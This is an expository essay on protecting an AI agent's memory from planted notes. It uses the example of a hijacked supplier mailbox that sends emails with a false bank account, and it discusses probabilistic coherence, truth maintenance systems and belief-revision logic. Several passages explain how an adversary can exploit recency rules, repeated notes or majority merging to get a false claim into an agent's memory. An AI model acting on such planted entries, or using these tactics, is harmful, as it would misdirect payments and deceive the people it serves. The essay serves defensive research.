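- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims.
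- Other things being equal, a more coherent set is more likely to be true once the reports have arrived.

The proof assumes conditions that favour coherence. Every report comes from an independent source with some credibility, and all the sources are equally reliable. "Other things being equal" means that the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the claims are true are held fixed. Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample compares two sets of three claims. For each set, the table gives the prior probability that none, one, two or all three claims are false, followed by the probability, given the reports, that all three are true.

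| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given good sources | All true, given weak sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

A good source is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a weak source only twice as likely. Good sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main danger with them is a single false claim, which is more probable in the first set. Weak sources often make two mistakes, which counts against the second set. A coherence score that ranks either set above the other is therefore wrong for one kind of source.

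Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest of the four assumptions is that any two sets can be compared. In their account, one set is more coherent than another only if it scores higher at every level of reliability, so some pairs can't be ranked.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler case in which two independent witnesses report the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable or merely guessing, and we do not know which. A guessing witness reports the claim with a probability equal to the claim's own prior probability, h. If r is the probability that a witness is reliable, the claim's probability after both reports is

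[h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)]

A surprising claim might have a prior of 1%, and a less surprising one a prior of 30%. If r is 50%, agreeing reports raise their probabilities to 99% and 89%. If r is 1%, the probabilities rise only to 4% and 31%, so the order reverses. Any coherence score that ranks one agreement above the other therefore gives the wrong order for one of these values of r. Olsson holds r fixed in each comparison but lets the prior, h, vary because he thinks it is too closely tied to coherence to count as a separate factor.

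This proof doesn't apply to the overlap measure, because that measure gives every case of full agreement the same score. But the measure fails in other cases. In an example from Olsson's 2002 paper, two people report that a die landed on one. In a second case, 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two". The two reports score higher because they agree fully, but the hundred reports give us better reason to believe that the die landed on one.

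Like Lewis's marbles argument, Olsson's 99% figure depends on the assumption that a false witness would rarely happen to make the surprising claim, so it does not apply to a thief.

These theorems show that no coherence score can always be right, but a score could still be right most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. A memory check could use such a score as a rule of thumb when its sources are independent and credible, but the adversary's notes do not meet that condition.

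### Huemer's reconsideration

Huemer later decided that his 1997 argument had not refuted coherentism. Huemer, in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), accepted the mathematics but questioned whether its assumptions expressed what coherentists believe. They need independence only to exclude witnesses who copy one another, and a weaker condition will do:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)

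The condition is that, once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false. Two reports that meet this condition can together raise the probability of A even if each is worthless alone.

But Huemer found that this combination has an odd consequence, which is that if neither witness reports A, their silence is also evidence for A. For the office, two mailboxes that never mentioned a new account would support the claim that the supplier had changed banks. He avoided this by redefining a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not report A:

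P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A | E₂, not-E₁) = P(A)

This definition is compatible with the weaker form of independence, and it no longer makes silence evidence for A. However, it gives each report some credibility in the ordinary sense. Suppose we have heard the first witness but not the second. If the second agrees, the probability of A will rise above its starting point, and if not, it will return there. The average of these outcomes is above the starting point, so the first report has already raised the probability. A follower of Lewis could accept all of this. Huemer still found coherentism implausible.

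The dispute matters less for a memory check than for philosophy, because the planted notes fail even the weaker condition. P2 would follow P1 whether or not 77 was right.

Huemer also rejected the assumption that coherence depends only on the contents of the reports. He compared two witnesses who independently assert A with one witness who asserts it twice. The contents are the same, but the second assertion adds evidence only when it comes from a second witness. A coherentist must therefore either count the source of each report as part of coherence or admit that coherence does not always add justification.

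### Estimating shared authorship

A memory check that counts agreement as evidence needs an estimate of the probability that one author wrote all the agreeing entries. In the example, the office must put that probability below about 0.4% for three notes to make 77 more likely than not. The office needs grounds other than the notes' agreement to justify such a low estimate.

The text may give clues that notes share an author. Three notes with the same unusual misspelling probably do, and in the earlier table agreement alone raised the probability of a single author from 5% to 90%. Detectors that treat close agreement as suspicious rely on similar reasoning. But the starting probability of 5% did not come from the text. Honest sources also agree, and an adversary can vary the wording or stop at two notes, where the ratio was highest.

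Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, showed that the result about worthless reports does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If two strangers both mention that the bank clerk wore a green tie, they probably saw the same clerk. But such details don't make agreement among an agent's notes more reliable, because a single author can put the same detail into every note.

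Origin labels are better evidence of authorship. If all three notes came from one mailbox, the check can treat them as one witness with a ratio of 8, which leaves the probability of 77 at 7.5% however many more notes arrive from that mailbox. If they came from a letter, a phone call and an email, the office must estimate the chance that one person controlled all three channels. If that chance were 0.1% and the rest of the example were unchanged, three agreeing reports would raise the probability of 77 to 72%. The 0.1% estimate would be far too low if the office had found the phone number in the email.

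## Truth maintenance: recording what each belief depends on

A memory can count three notes from one mailbox as one source only if it records where each note came from. After the office discovers a fraud, it needs similar records to find everything the agent concluded from the fraudulent notes. Truth maintenance systems, which programmers have built since the 1970s, keep such records. A separate reasoning program draws the conclusions, and the truth maintenance system stores what each one depends on and works out which still have support when something changes.

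### Nodes, justifications and circular support

The computer scientist Jon Doyle described his truth maintenance system in 1979 and restated it compactly in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992). In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) place it among several early systems that predate a standard theory of rational belief change and whose designers cared mainly about what a computer could do in practice.

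The system stores nodes, each of which stands for a claim, and it ignores what the claims mean. All its information about them comes from justifications, which have the form

(I, O, c)

If the system accepts every claim in the list I and no claim in the list O, it must also accept the claim c. An ordinary inference has an empty O. If both lists are empty, c is a premise, which the system accepts unconditionally. If O is not empty, c is an assumption, such as "the mailbox is reliable, unless someone has taken it over".

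The system labels the nodes it accepts IN and all others OUT. OUT means only that a claim lacks a valid argument, so an OUT claim may still be true. *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1994) names two principles for assigning the labels. Stability requires a node to be IN exactly when at least one of its justifications is valid under the current labels. Groundedness, or well-founded support, requires every IN node to have a noncircular argument.

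Groundedness matters when two claims support only each other. Suppose the memory holds nothing about the supplier except two justifications:

the old account is closed → the account ends in 77

the account ends in 77 → the old account is closed

Stability allows both claims to be labelled IN or both OUT. But neither claim has a noncircular argument, because each depends on the other. Groundedness therefore requires both to be OUT, however well they fit together.

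This protection disappears if the agent enters each claim as a premise. Each claim then has a one-step, noncircular argument, so both are IN. Planted notes would normally enter this way, because P1 and P3 are bare assertions and neither is given as a reason for the other. An agent that stores every assertion in an email as a fact makes each one a premise.

A safer design records as a premise only that an email from this mailbox gave the account as 77, which is true even if the email is a fraud. The claim that the account ends in 77 then follows from that premise and the assumption that the mailbox is reliable, and the office can later give up the assumption.

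### Backtracking from a contradiction

Doyle complained that many writers wrongly credited his system with keeping beliefs consistent. Its basic operations only make the labels match the justifications. The reasoning program has to declare which claims contradict one another, and a separate procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then looks for a belief to give up.

Suppose the office's program makes three assumptions, each of which holds unless there is evidence against it: the invoice is right, the payment log is right, and the mailbox is reliable. The invoice and the log each justify 41, and the mailbox justifies 77. The program also declares that 41 and 77 contradict each other. All three assumptions start IN, so the contradiction is IN as well, and the procedure runs as follows:

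1. The backtracker follows the justifications from the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. If the system is currently using the log as its support for 41, these are the log and the mailbox.
2. It picks one of them as the culprit, say the mailbox.
3. It adds a justification for the culprit's exception. Here the exception is that someone has taken over the mailbox, and the justification is that the log is right and the two conflict.
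4. The system updates its labels. The mailbox assumption, 77 and the contradiction all go OUT.

The backtracker could equally have picked the log. The invoice would then have kept 41 IN, so the contradiction would have remained and the backtracker would have had to choose again, between the invoice and the mailbox. If it chose at random each time, 41 would survive in three cases out of four. In the fourth case, the memory would be consistent but the office would pay the thief.

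41 has the advantage only because it rests on two assumptions. If each planted note had its own assumption, the advantage would shift to 77, because the backtracker would have to defeat three assumptions to remove 77 but only two to remove 41.

Backtracking never removes premises, so if the agent had entered both 41 and 77 as premises, the contradiction would stay in the memory.

### Environments and nogoods

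Doyle's system works with one set of labels at a time, which makes it hard to compare two rival stories. Johan de Kleer, who wrote programs for finding faults in electronic circuits, needed to do exactly that. His solution, in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), was to store with every claim the sets of assumptions that support it. The system uses four definitions:

- An environment is a set of assumptions.
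- A claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications.
- A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.
- A claim's label is the list of the smallest consistent environments in which it holds.

A label is therefore a set of environments instead of a single IN or OUT mark. A claim with an empty label has no consistent support, and a premise holds in the empty environment, which contains no assumptions.

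When the reasoning program adds a justification, the system takes one environment from the label of each claim that the justification uses and merges them into one set, repeating this for every combination of environments. It then discards any set that contains a nogood or a smaller set on the list. Suppose the warehouse reports a delivery from the supplier. The claim "Pay for this delivery into 41" depends on the delivery, which depends on {warehouse}, and on the account number, which depends on either {invoice} or {log}. The claim's label therefore contains {invoice, warehouse} and {log, warehouse}.

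Circular support also fails here. If the closed account and the number 77 justify only each other, neither can get an environment from the other, so both labels stay empty. The labels don't depend on the order in which entries arrive, so an adversary gains nothing by adding entries first or last.

For the supplier's account, the nogoods are {invoice, mailbox} and {log, mailbox}. The system keeps both 41 and 77 without choosing between them, and it never draws a conclusion that depends on both. In de Kleer's circuit programs, each assumption was that one component worked, so a nogood meant that at least one component in the set was faulty. The next measurement could narrow the search. Calling the supplier on a number the office already had can do the same. If the office treats the answer "41" as certain, {mailbox} becomes a nogood by itself, so the fault must lie in the mailbox.

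### One assumption per source or one per entry

De Kleer let the designer decide what counts as an assumption, and said this could be difficult. For the five notes, that decision determines which number looks better supported.

| Claim | Label with one assumption per source | Label with one assumption per entry |
|---|---|---|
| The account ends in 41 | {invoice}, {log} | {H1}, {H2} |
| The account ends in 77 | {mailbox} | {P1}, {P2}, {P3} |

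With one assumption per source, all three planted notes rest on {mailbox}, so the label for 77 lists that environment once. Three hundred notes from the mailbox would leave the label unchanged. With one assumption per entry, 77 has three environments and 41 has two, and each new planted note adds another for 77. De Kleer did not propose counting environments as votes, but a memory check that counted them would favor 41 under the first scheme and 77 under the second, from the same five notes.

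Labels can also show that an apparent second source is not independent. Suppose the payment software had merely copied the account number from the invoice. The log's support for 41 would need both assumptions, {invoice, log}, and the system would discard that set because {invoice} alone is enough. That would leave one source for 41 and one for 77. The same rule discounts a call to a phone number taken from the email, because any confirmation of 77 would rest on {mailbox, phone}, and {mailbox} alone already supports 77.

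Both examples work only if someone records the link. A thief who controls a mailbox and a separate telephone line can supply two environments, {mailbox} and {phone}, that look independent. The system cannot discover a common cause that its justifications leave out, so the estimate of shared authorship that probability theory requires must still come from outside the system.

### Withdrawing the mailbox

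The main benefit comes after the fraud. Once the supplier's bookkeeper has asked about the missing money and exposed the takeover of the mailbox, the office declares {mailbox} a nogood. The system then deletes every environment that contains the mailbox assumption, with three effects:

- The label of 77 becomes empty.
- "Pay for this delivery into 77", which rested on {mailbox, warehouse}, loses its support as well.
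- "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays", which rested on {mailbox} and separately on {warehouse}, keeps the second environment and survives.

This method doesn't require anyone to find the planted notes one by one or know how many there were. De Kleer recommended it over deleting justifications directly, which can force the system to restore old nogoods and recompute labels throughout the memory.

Withdrawing a whole source can remove too much. The supplier may have sent honest emails from the same mailbox for years, and any claim that rests only on those emails will disappear too. The office could split the assumption by date, treating the mailbox before April and the mailbox since April as two sources. But it would need to know when the takeover happened, and splitting at too late a date would leave planted notes in place.

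Labels can also deal with the payment record, which survives if the office deletes only P1 to P3. The record is accurate and should stay. But if the agent concludes from it that the supplier's account ends in 77, that conclusion depends on the mailbox as well as the log, because the agent sent the money there only after reading P1. Withdrawing the mailbox removes the conclusion if its label is {log, mailbox}, but the false number survives if the label is only {log}.

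Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MemTX, a memory that follows such links from beliefs to actions. When someone revokes a belief, MemTX revokes the beliefs derived from it, sets aside summaries for rebuilding, and either reverses the resulting actions or records them as irreversible. A program explored 5.5 million states of a small version, with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions, and found no active record derived from a revoked one. An earlier check had exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction failed to withdraw everything that depended on it.

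### Dependencies that nobody recorded

The guarantee behind MemTX covers only recorded links. Li and colleagues write that "a derivation never written down is never repaired". Doyle and de Kleer could assume complete records because their reasoning programs reported every inference. De Kleer also required different forms of the same claim to share one node.

A language model that rewrites its notes in its own words may break both conditions. Suppose the agent reads ten entries, including P1, and writes "Supplier details are up to date; use the new account." The new entry has different wording, and the model has not reported which of the ten entries it used. The software could record all ten as dependencies, but *MemShift* (2026) points out that a list of what a model read only approximates what its output depends on. If the model ignored nine entries, withdrawing any of those nine would remove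 the new note needlessly. If P1 had instead reached the model through an old summary with no recorded sources, the list would not include P1.

The office could instead keep only the original messages and derive everything else from them again after a withdrawal. Nebel (1989) showed in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* that revising a finite base of beliefs removes unsupported consequences without a separate record of reasons. This works cleanly when the same base always yields the same conclusions. But a language model may summarise the same messages differently each time, so the office could lose or change honest notes while removing the fraudulent ones.

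*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much missing dependencies matter. The agent in the study publishes software and other objects, but only if they pass verification. To avoid repeating checks, it remembers which objects have passed. In one simulated history, a software library passed because its components passed, and the components relied on a valid signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentioned a notice revoking the key. Six sessions after that, the user asked the agent to publish the library. The stored verdict had been true when the agent wrote it, but it did not mention the key. An agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published the library without checking it again.

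The Tether system stores with each verdict the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads a verdict, Tether follows these links through the whole memory and marks the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed. With the ordinary memory, the agent published 62% of the objects whose failure was further back in the chain of dependencies. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

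Those conversations stated each dependency alongside the verdict. When dependencies came up in a separate session, Tether missed some of them, and the rate of unsafe publication rose to 9.4% if they came before the verdict and 22.1% if they came after. Across these tests, the agent published one of the 370 failing objects for which Tether had recorded every link, and 40 of the 81 with a missing link. The experiment had no adversary. An attacker planting notes would have a reason to spread a claim and its consequences over several sessions, which might make links even harder to capture.

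Other recent systems differ mainly in where they get their dependencies. Some assume that the records are complete. Under that assumption, *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that withdrawing everything derived from an invalid source cut exposure to invalidated memory to zero, compared with 69.8% to 94.3% in systems without this step. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a checker that found every directly or indirectly affected item when its designers supplied the true dependencies. *AutoResearch*, a 2026 framework for automating research with several AI agents, keeps a ledger of evidence. Its documentation matches the ledger to Doyle's and de Kleer's systems in simple cases, although the ledger has no nogoods.

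*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as truth maintenance over natural-language memory, but the benchmark's annotations supplied the links. Even with those links, the benefit for final answers was uncertain. On a benchmark of 300 questions, switching off the step that passes changes along the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. PACMI also keeps outdated entries for questions about the past, which is useful for investigating fraud because the office could stop using P1 without destroying the evidence.

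Language models can also look for the dependencies. In *TRACE* (2026), one step proposes earlier entries that a new observation may have undermined, and another checks each proposal against the original observations. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the method isn't guaranteed to find every implicit dependency. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) similarly warns that wrong judgements can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions. An adversary who writes some of the text that the model judges may be able to cause such errors.

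### The cost of keeping labels

Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of the rival theory of belief revision, objected that keeping track of reasons takes too many resources. The worst case for de Kleer's labels is severe because n assumptions can form 2ⁿ environments. De Kleer nevertheless considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions. It stores only the smallest environments for each claim, and a small nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. He argued that only a contrived problem, or one with about 2ⁿ solutions, would force the system to consider all 2ⁿ environments.

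Labels can still grow very large when each memory entry is a separate assumption. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 facts, and the memory holds two entries for each, one from the invoice file and one from the payment log. With one assumption per entry, the conclusion's label has 2²⁰ environments, more than a million. With one assumption per source, it has only two, {invoice} and {log}, because either source is enough alone and a set containing both is redundant. Grouping entries by source therefore saves work and also keeps repeated notes from looking like independent support.

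A memory that only needs to find what a withdrawal affects can do without environments. It can store direct links between entries and follow them when someone withdraws one. The checker in *Grounded Continuation* answered such queries in under a microsecond, in conversations of up to 2,000 turns. For a language-model memory, identifying the links is likely to be harder than following them.

### Removal after discovery

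Truth maintenance mainly provides full removal, one of the four guarantees the office might want. If the records are complete and someone identifies the bad source, the system can withdraw every entry and conclusion that depends only on that source, but it can't recover money that has already left the bank.

Truth maintenance cannot provide exclusion, because the system stores P1 as readily as H1. Outvoting requires a rule for comparing labels, at least one honest source, and assumptions that the designer has assigned by source. Containment requires a further rule that checks what a payment depends on before the agent makes it. For example, the payment tool could refuse any payment that has no support outside the mailbox. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) lists MemLineage among the systems that restrict sensitive actions based on the history of the entries behind them.

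Removal also depends on the agent recording the discovery. Of the 15 unsafe publications that remained in Tether's main test, 11 involved objects that had failed directly. Each time, the user had mentioned the failure in passing while asking for something else, and the old verdict stayed in memory. An agent could miss a bookkeeper's question about a missing payment in the same way if it came in the middle of an email about something else.

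An office that learns of the takeover but doubts its dependency records can take the cruder option of distrusting and rechecking everything the agent has stored since the takeover. The Tether experiments included a similar rule that withdrew every verdict recorded before the latest failure. It was as safe as following the links, but the agent had to make 32% more checks.

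## Belief revision: what happens when a new claim conflicts with old ones

Truth maintenance is most useful once someone has exposed the fraud. When P1 arrives, nobody has exposed it yet, and the agent must choose between the new number and the one it already believes. Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies such choices. Its dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

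### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, which contains every logical consequence of the sentences in it. That makes K infinite, so practical systems store a finite belief base and derive the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways in which K can change:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing.
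- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first gives up the denial of p, written ¬p, and then adds p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Deciding which claim to give up is hard because logic alone does not determine the choice. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database with four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four has to be given up.

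AGM therefore does not define one correct revision. It lists postulates that every reasonable revision should satisfy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains all its own consequences (Cn). |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p and the old beliefs. |
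| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The result contains no contradiction unless p is one. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond learning p and then adding q. |
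| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits the beliefs held after p, learning both together gives at least as much. |

Belief revision takes two inputs, the belief set and the new sentence. The source of the sentence is not one of them, so "the account ends in 77" has the same effect whether it comes from the bank or a thief.

### Entrenchment

In AGM, the agent chooses what to give up using an ordering called epistemic entrenchment. If q is more entrenched than p, written p < q, the agent would rather give up p. When p implies q, q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent can't give up q and keep p. The conjunction "p and q" must be exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two, because giving up either one means giving up the conjunction. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that orderings of this kind and contractions that satisfy the full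 AGM postulates determine each other.

Gärdenfors credits Hans Rott with a simple rule for revision. To revise by p, an agent keeps the old beliefs that are more entrenched than ¬p, then adds p.

Suppose the agent believes that the supplier has an account ending in 41 and that the supplier has only one account. Together these imply that no account of the supplier's ends in 77. If the agent has no other grounds for that denial, it is as entrenched as the weaker of the two beliefs. When P1 arrives, three things can happen:

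- If "only one account" is more entrenched, the agent drops 41 and believes that the account ends in 77.
- If 41 is more entrenched, the agent drops "only one account" and believes that the supplier has two.
- If they tie, the agent drops both.

The agent believes in the account ending in 77 every time, because the Success postulate requires it to accept the new claim. The ordering affects only which old beliefs it gives up.

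Entrenchment, as AGM's founders described it, is also a poor measure of trustworthiness. Gärdenfors based it on how useful a belief is for planning and inquiry, and allowed equally certain beliefs to differ in entrenchment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the original idea was to give up single facts before beliefs with more explanatory power, such as laws of nature. By that standard P3 might rank rather high, since it explains the honest notes.

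### The last writer or the first

From here on, I treat the five notes as claims about the account today and take it as certain that the supplier has only one account. An agent that obeys Success then believes whichever number it heard last. A single planted note switches it to 77, and a single honest note switches it back, even after ten notes of the other kind.

A cautious designer might try the opposite rule and accept a claim only if it is consistent with what the agent already believes:

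new beliefs = K + p if ¬p ∉ K, and K otherwise

Now the agent keeps whichever number it heard first. The table shows both rules for a memory that starts with nothing about the account.

| Order of arrival | Always accept | Accept only if consistent |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, P1, P2, P3 | 77 | 41 |
| P1, P2, P3, H1, H2 | 41 | 77 |
| H1, P1, P2, P3, H2 | 41 | 41 |
| P1, H1, H2, P2, P3 | 77 | 77 |

In the last row, the adversary writes both before and after the honest sources and wins under either rule. It isn't hard to send emails at both times. Under the first rule, the adversary only needs to write after the latest invoice and before the payment.

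The second rule does guarantee exclusion, meaning that once an honest note has settled the question, no number of planted notes that contradict it can get in. But the rule also rejects the supplier's own announcement if the supplier really changes banks. If the memory had no earlier note on the question, the rule is worse than no protection, because it accepts P1 and then rejects every honest correction.

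Dates weaken the guarantee further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes revision, where the agent learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world itself has changed. Someone may know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. She should conclude that there is no magazine if she hears that the table holds a book, but not if she hears that somebody has since put a book there. A designer can represent this difference by attaching a time to each sentence. "41 in March" and "77 in April" are then consistent, so the cautious rule accepts P1 even if H1 came first. To restore the conflict, the designer can assume that accounts stay the same unless there is good reason to think otherwise, but must then decide whether an email is a good reason.

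The Success postulate becomes harmless if the agent stores only that the mailbox reported 77, as in the safer design for truth maintenance. But the agent still has to choose between 41 and 77 when it needs to act on one of them.

### Core beliefs and credible claims

Logicians also had reason to doubt Success, since real people often refuse to believe what they hear. In 1997 Makinson proposed screened revision, in which some beliefs form a protected core. If a new claim is consistent with the core, the agent revises its other beliefs to fit. If not, it rejects the claim.

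Both of the earlier rules are special cases. If the core is empty, the agent accepts every consistent claim, so the last writer wins. If the core contains every belief, the agent accepts only claims that fit them all, so the first writer wins. For anything in between, the designer has to choose the core. If it contains only "the supplier has one account", then 77 can still replace 41. If it also contains 41, the agent will never accept 77, even if 77 is true. And if the agent automatically promotes long-held beliefs to the core, an adversary who writes 77 first will eventually have it protected.

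Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, generalised the idea. They start with a set C of credible sentences and define

K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p ∈ C, and K otherwise

They then consider possible conditions on C. One is that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible. Another is that if "p or q" is credible, at least one of p and q is too. They prove that if C meets both conditions and no contradiction is credible, the method amounts to choosing a set of core beliefs and accepting whatever does not contradict it.

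The theorem constrains the structure of C but doesn't determine what it contains. Hansson and colleagues give the example of a claim that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, which an agent might reject because of its content alone. But a supplier changing its bank account is ordinary, so a filter for incredible content would let P1 through.

### Repeated and supporting claims

A planted cluster arrives as a sequence, which makes it important how one revision affects the next. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for this in 1997. They apply to an agent that ranks all possible situations by plausibility as well as holding beliefs:

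1. If q implies p, learning p and then q leads to the same beliefs as learning q alone.
2. If q contradicts p, learning p and then q leads to the same beliefs as learning q alone.
3. If learning q alone would make the agent believe p, then so does learning p and then q.
4. If learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, then neither does learning p and then q.

The second postulate is a strong version of the rule that the last writer wins. If H1 arrives and then P1, the agent believes exactly what it would have believed if H1 had never arrived. *On the Logic of Iterated Non-prioritised Revision* (Booth, 2005) notes that some logicians object to this postulate.

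Booth combined these ideas with a protected core. He begins with a six-year-old who says he had lunch at school with King Gustav. A parent dismisses the story, then sees on the television news that the king made a surprise visit to a local school that day. The rejected report now seems much more believable, so discarding it completely would have been a mistake.

The television station did not get its news from the boy, so its report was independent support for his claim. If the agent rejects P1 and then reads in P3 that the supplier has closed its old account, a later claim again supports a rejected one, but the same person wrote both notes. A rule that revives rejected claims whenever later claims support them would therefore help the adversary, unless it also checks that the later support is independent.

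Repetition raises a similar problem. In Booth's basic model, the agent rejects a claim that contradicts its core beliefs however many times it receives it, "be it one or one billion". Booth concedes that one might expect enough repetition to loosen a core belief, but he finds a fixed core reasonable when the repetition comes from a single source.

In other models, repetition does matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "improvement" operators, which Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez introduced in 2008. Each input makes a claim more plausible, and the agent may believe it only after several inputs. That seems a sensible way to learn from many weak observations, but it also means that P1 to P3 could succeed together even if P1 would fail alone.

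Booth's model has a second type of input that changes the core. The office could use it for a change of account that a colleague has confirmed by calling a known number, and treat all email as ordinary input. The 41 in the core would then resist emails but could still be replaced after a real change of bank. An email and a confirmed call can contain the same sentence, so the software has to tell them apart by channel.

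### Why the content cannot supply the ranking

Each of these repairs needs a core, a credible set or a ranking, and the logic does not provide one. Suppose a memory contains nothing about the account, and we swap the numbers 41 and 77 throughout its possible inputs. Consistent sets of sentences stay consistent, and every implication still holds. So for any ranking that satisfies the postulates and favours 41, the swap produces another that also satisfies them but favours 77.

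Designers can look outside logic for grounds to prefer one belief over another. Doyle listed several that people use: a belief may deserve to be more entrenched because it is more specific, more recent, older, more probable, or from a source of higher authority. For the supplier's account, preferring the more recent belief favours 77 and preferring the older one favours 41, as under the last-writer and first-writer rules. Authority could break the tie, but only if the agent has recorded who sent each note.

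Such guidelines often conflict. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining them is equivalent to combining several voters' preferences into one ranking. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that no method of doing this can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of those conditions is that no single voter always prevails, so a designer can avoid this result by letting one guideline override the rest, for example by putting the authority of the source first.

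### Merging several sources

Merging considers all the reports together and on equal terms, so their order doesn't matter. Konieczny and Pino Pérez developed the standard postulates for merging under integrity constraints, conditions the result must satisfy whatever the sources report. Here the constraint could be that the supplier has exactly one account, ending in either 41 or 77.

One of their postulates requires fairness between two reports that each satisfy the constraint. If the merged result is compatible with one, it must be compatible with the other. Suppose one report gives 41 and the other 77. The result must allow at least one of the numbers, so by fairness it must allow both, and the merged belief is "41 or 77". An agent that reaches this result should ask someone before it pays.

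With more than two reports, the designer has to decide whether repeating a claim should give it more weight. A majority operator satisfies a further postulate that enough copies of a report will make it prevail over any set of rival reports. This is reasonable when each copy comes from a different witness, but it also guarantees that an adversary who can add reports freely can make his own prevail.

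At the other extreme, a rule can choose the results that minimize their largest disagreement with any single report, so copies of a report make no difference. But if every wrong number counts as an equal disagreement, 41 and 77 tie as soon as each has one report, and the merged belief is again "41 or 77". The adversary can't establish 77 this way, but one note is enough to stop the agent from relying on 41.

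When a rule measures the size of a disagreement, a source can also influence the result by exaggerating. Suppose two sources report the day of the month on which a delivery is due, and the rule picks the day that minimises the larger of the two errors. One source reports the 21st. The other believes the delivery is due on the 11th, but if it reports that day, the rule picks the 16th. If it reports the 1st instead, the rule picks the 11th, as it wanted.

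Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis analysed such misreporting in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2007). They measured a source's gain by how well the merged result agrees with the source's true beliefs, and found that, in general, many merging rules let a source gain by misreporting. Rules that ignore the size of a disagreement resist this better. Suppose a rule picks the answer compatible with the most reports. An honest report supports every answer its source considers possible and no others. Any other report can only withhold support from an answer the source favours or give support to one it rejects, so the source gains nothing by misreporting.

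That result gives the office only limited protection. The thief wants the answer 77, and under the counting rule his best report is "77". The theorem implies that a more elaborate lie would work no better, but this one still counts as a full vote. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of sources, so the thief still gets three votes if the office counts notes instead of origins.

### The dispute over keeping reasons

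Revision and merging work with claims without requiring a record of why the agent holds them. Gärdenfors thought that was an advantage, and he and Doyle debated it in terms of two theories. The foundations theory, which truth maintenance follows, requires a recorded reason for every belief. The coherence theory requires only that beliefs be consistent and that changes be as small as possible.

AGM's notion of coherence is weaker than mutual support. In *Coherentist Contraction*, Hansson gives the example of a man who believes he posted a letter to a colleague in Buenos Aires and that the colleague has read it. Giving up the first belief while keeping the second would be incoherent without some new explanation, such as that a friend carried a copy. AGM permits it because neither sentence logically implies the other. Hansson also defined a contraction that can end only in coherent sets of beliefs.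 He found that it coincides with ordinary contraction on a finite belief base, an approach most logicians had associated with the foundations theory.

Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, calling it "intellectually extremely costly" in a passage that Doyle quotes. People seldom remember why they believe something, and they often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. He added that agents don't often have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would stay justified even if nobody checked.

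Doyle replied in 1992 that a useful machine need not share people's forgetfulness. He also compared how much computation the two approaches need. If reasons have no exceptions, updating the beliefs takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs that the reasons mention. Revising with a fixed entrenchment ordering can take time exponential in the size of the belief base, using the representation that Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed. The ordering would also have to change as the agent drew new inferences, and AGM gives no rule for changing it. Doyle did not have a precise estimate of how much computation that would take, but he argued that if an ordering really contained all the information in a set of reasons, updating it should take about as much as updating the reasons.

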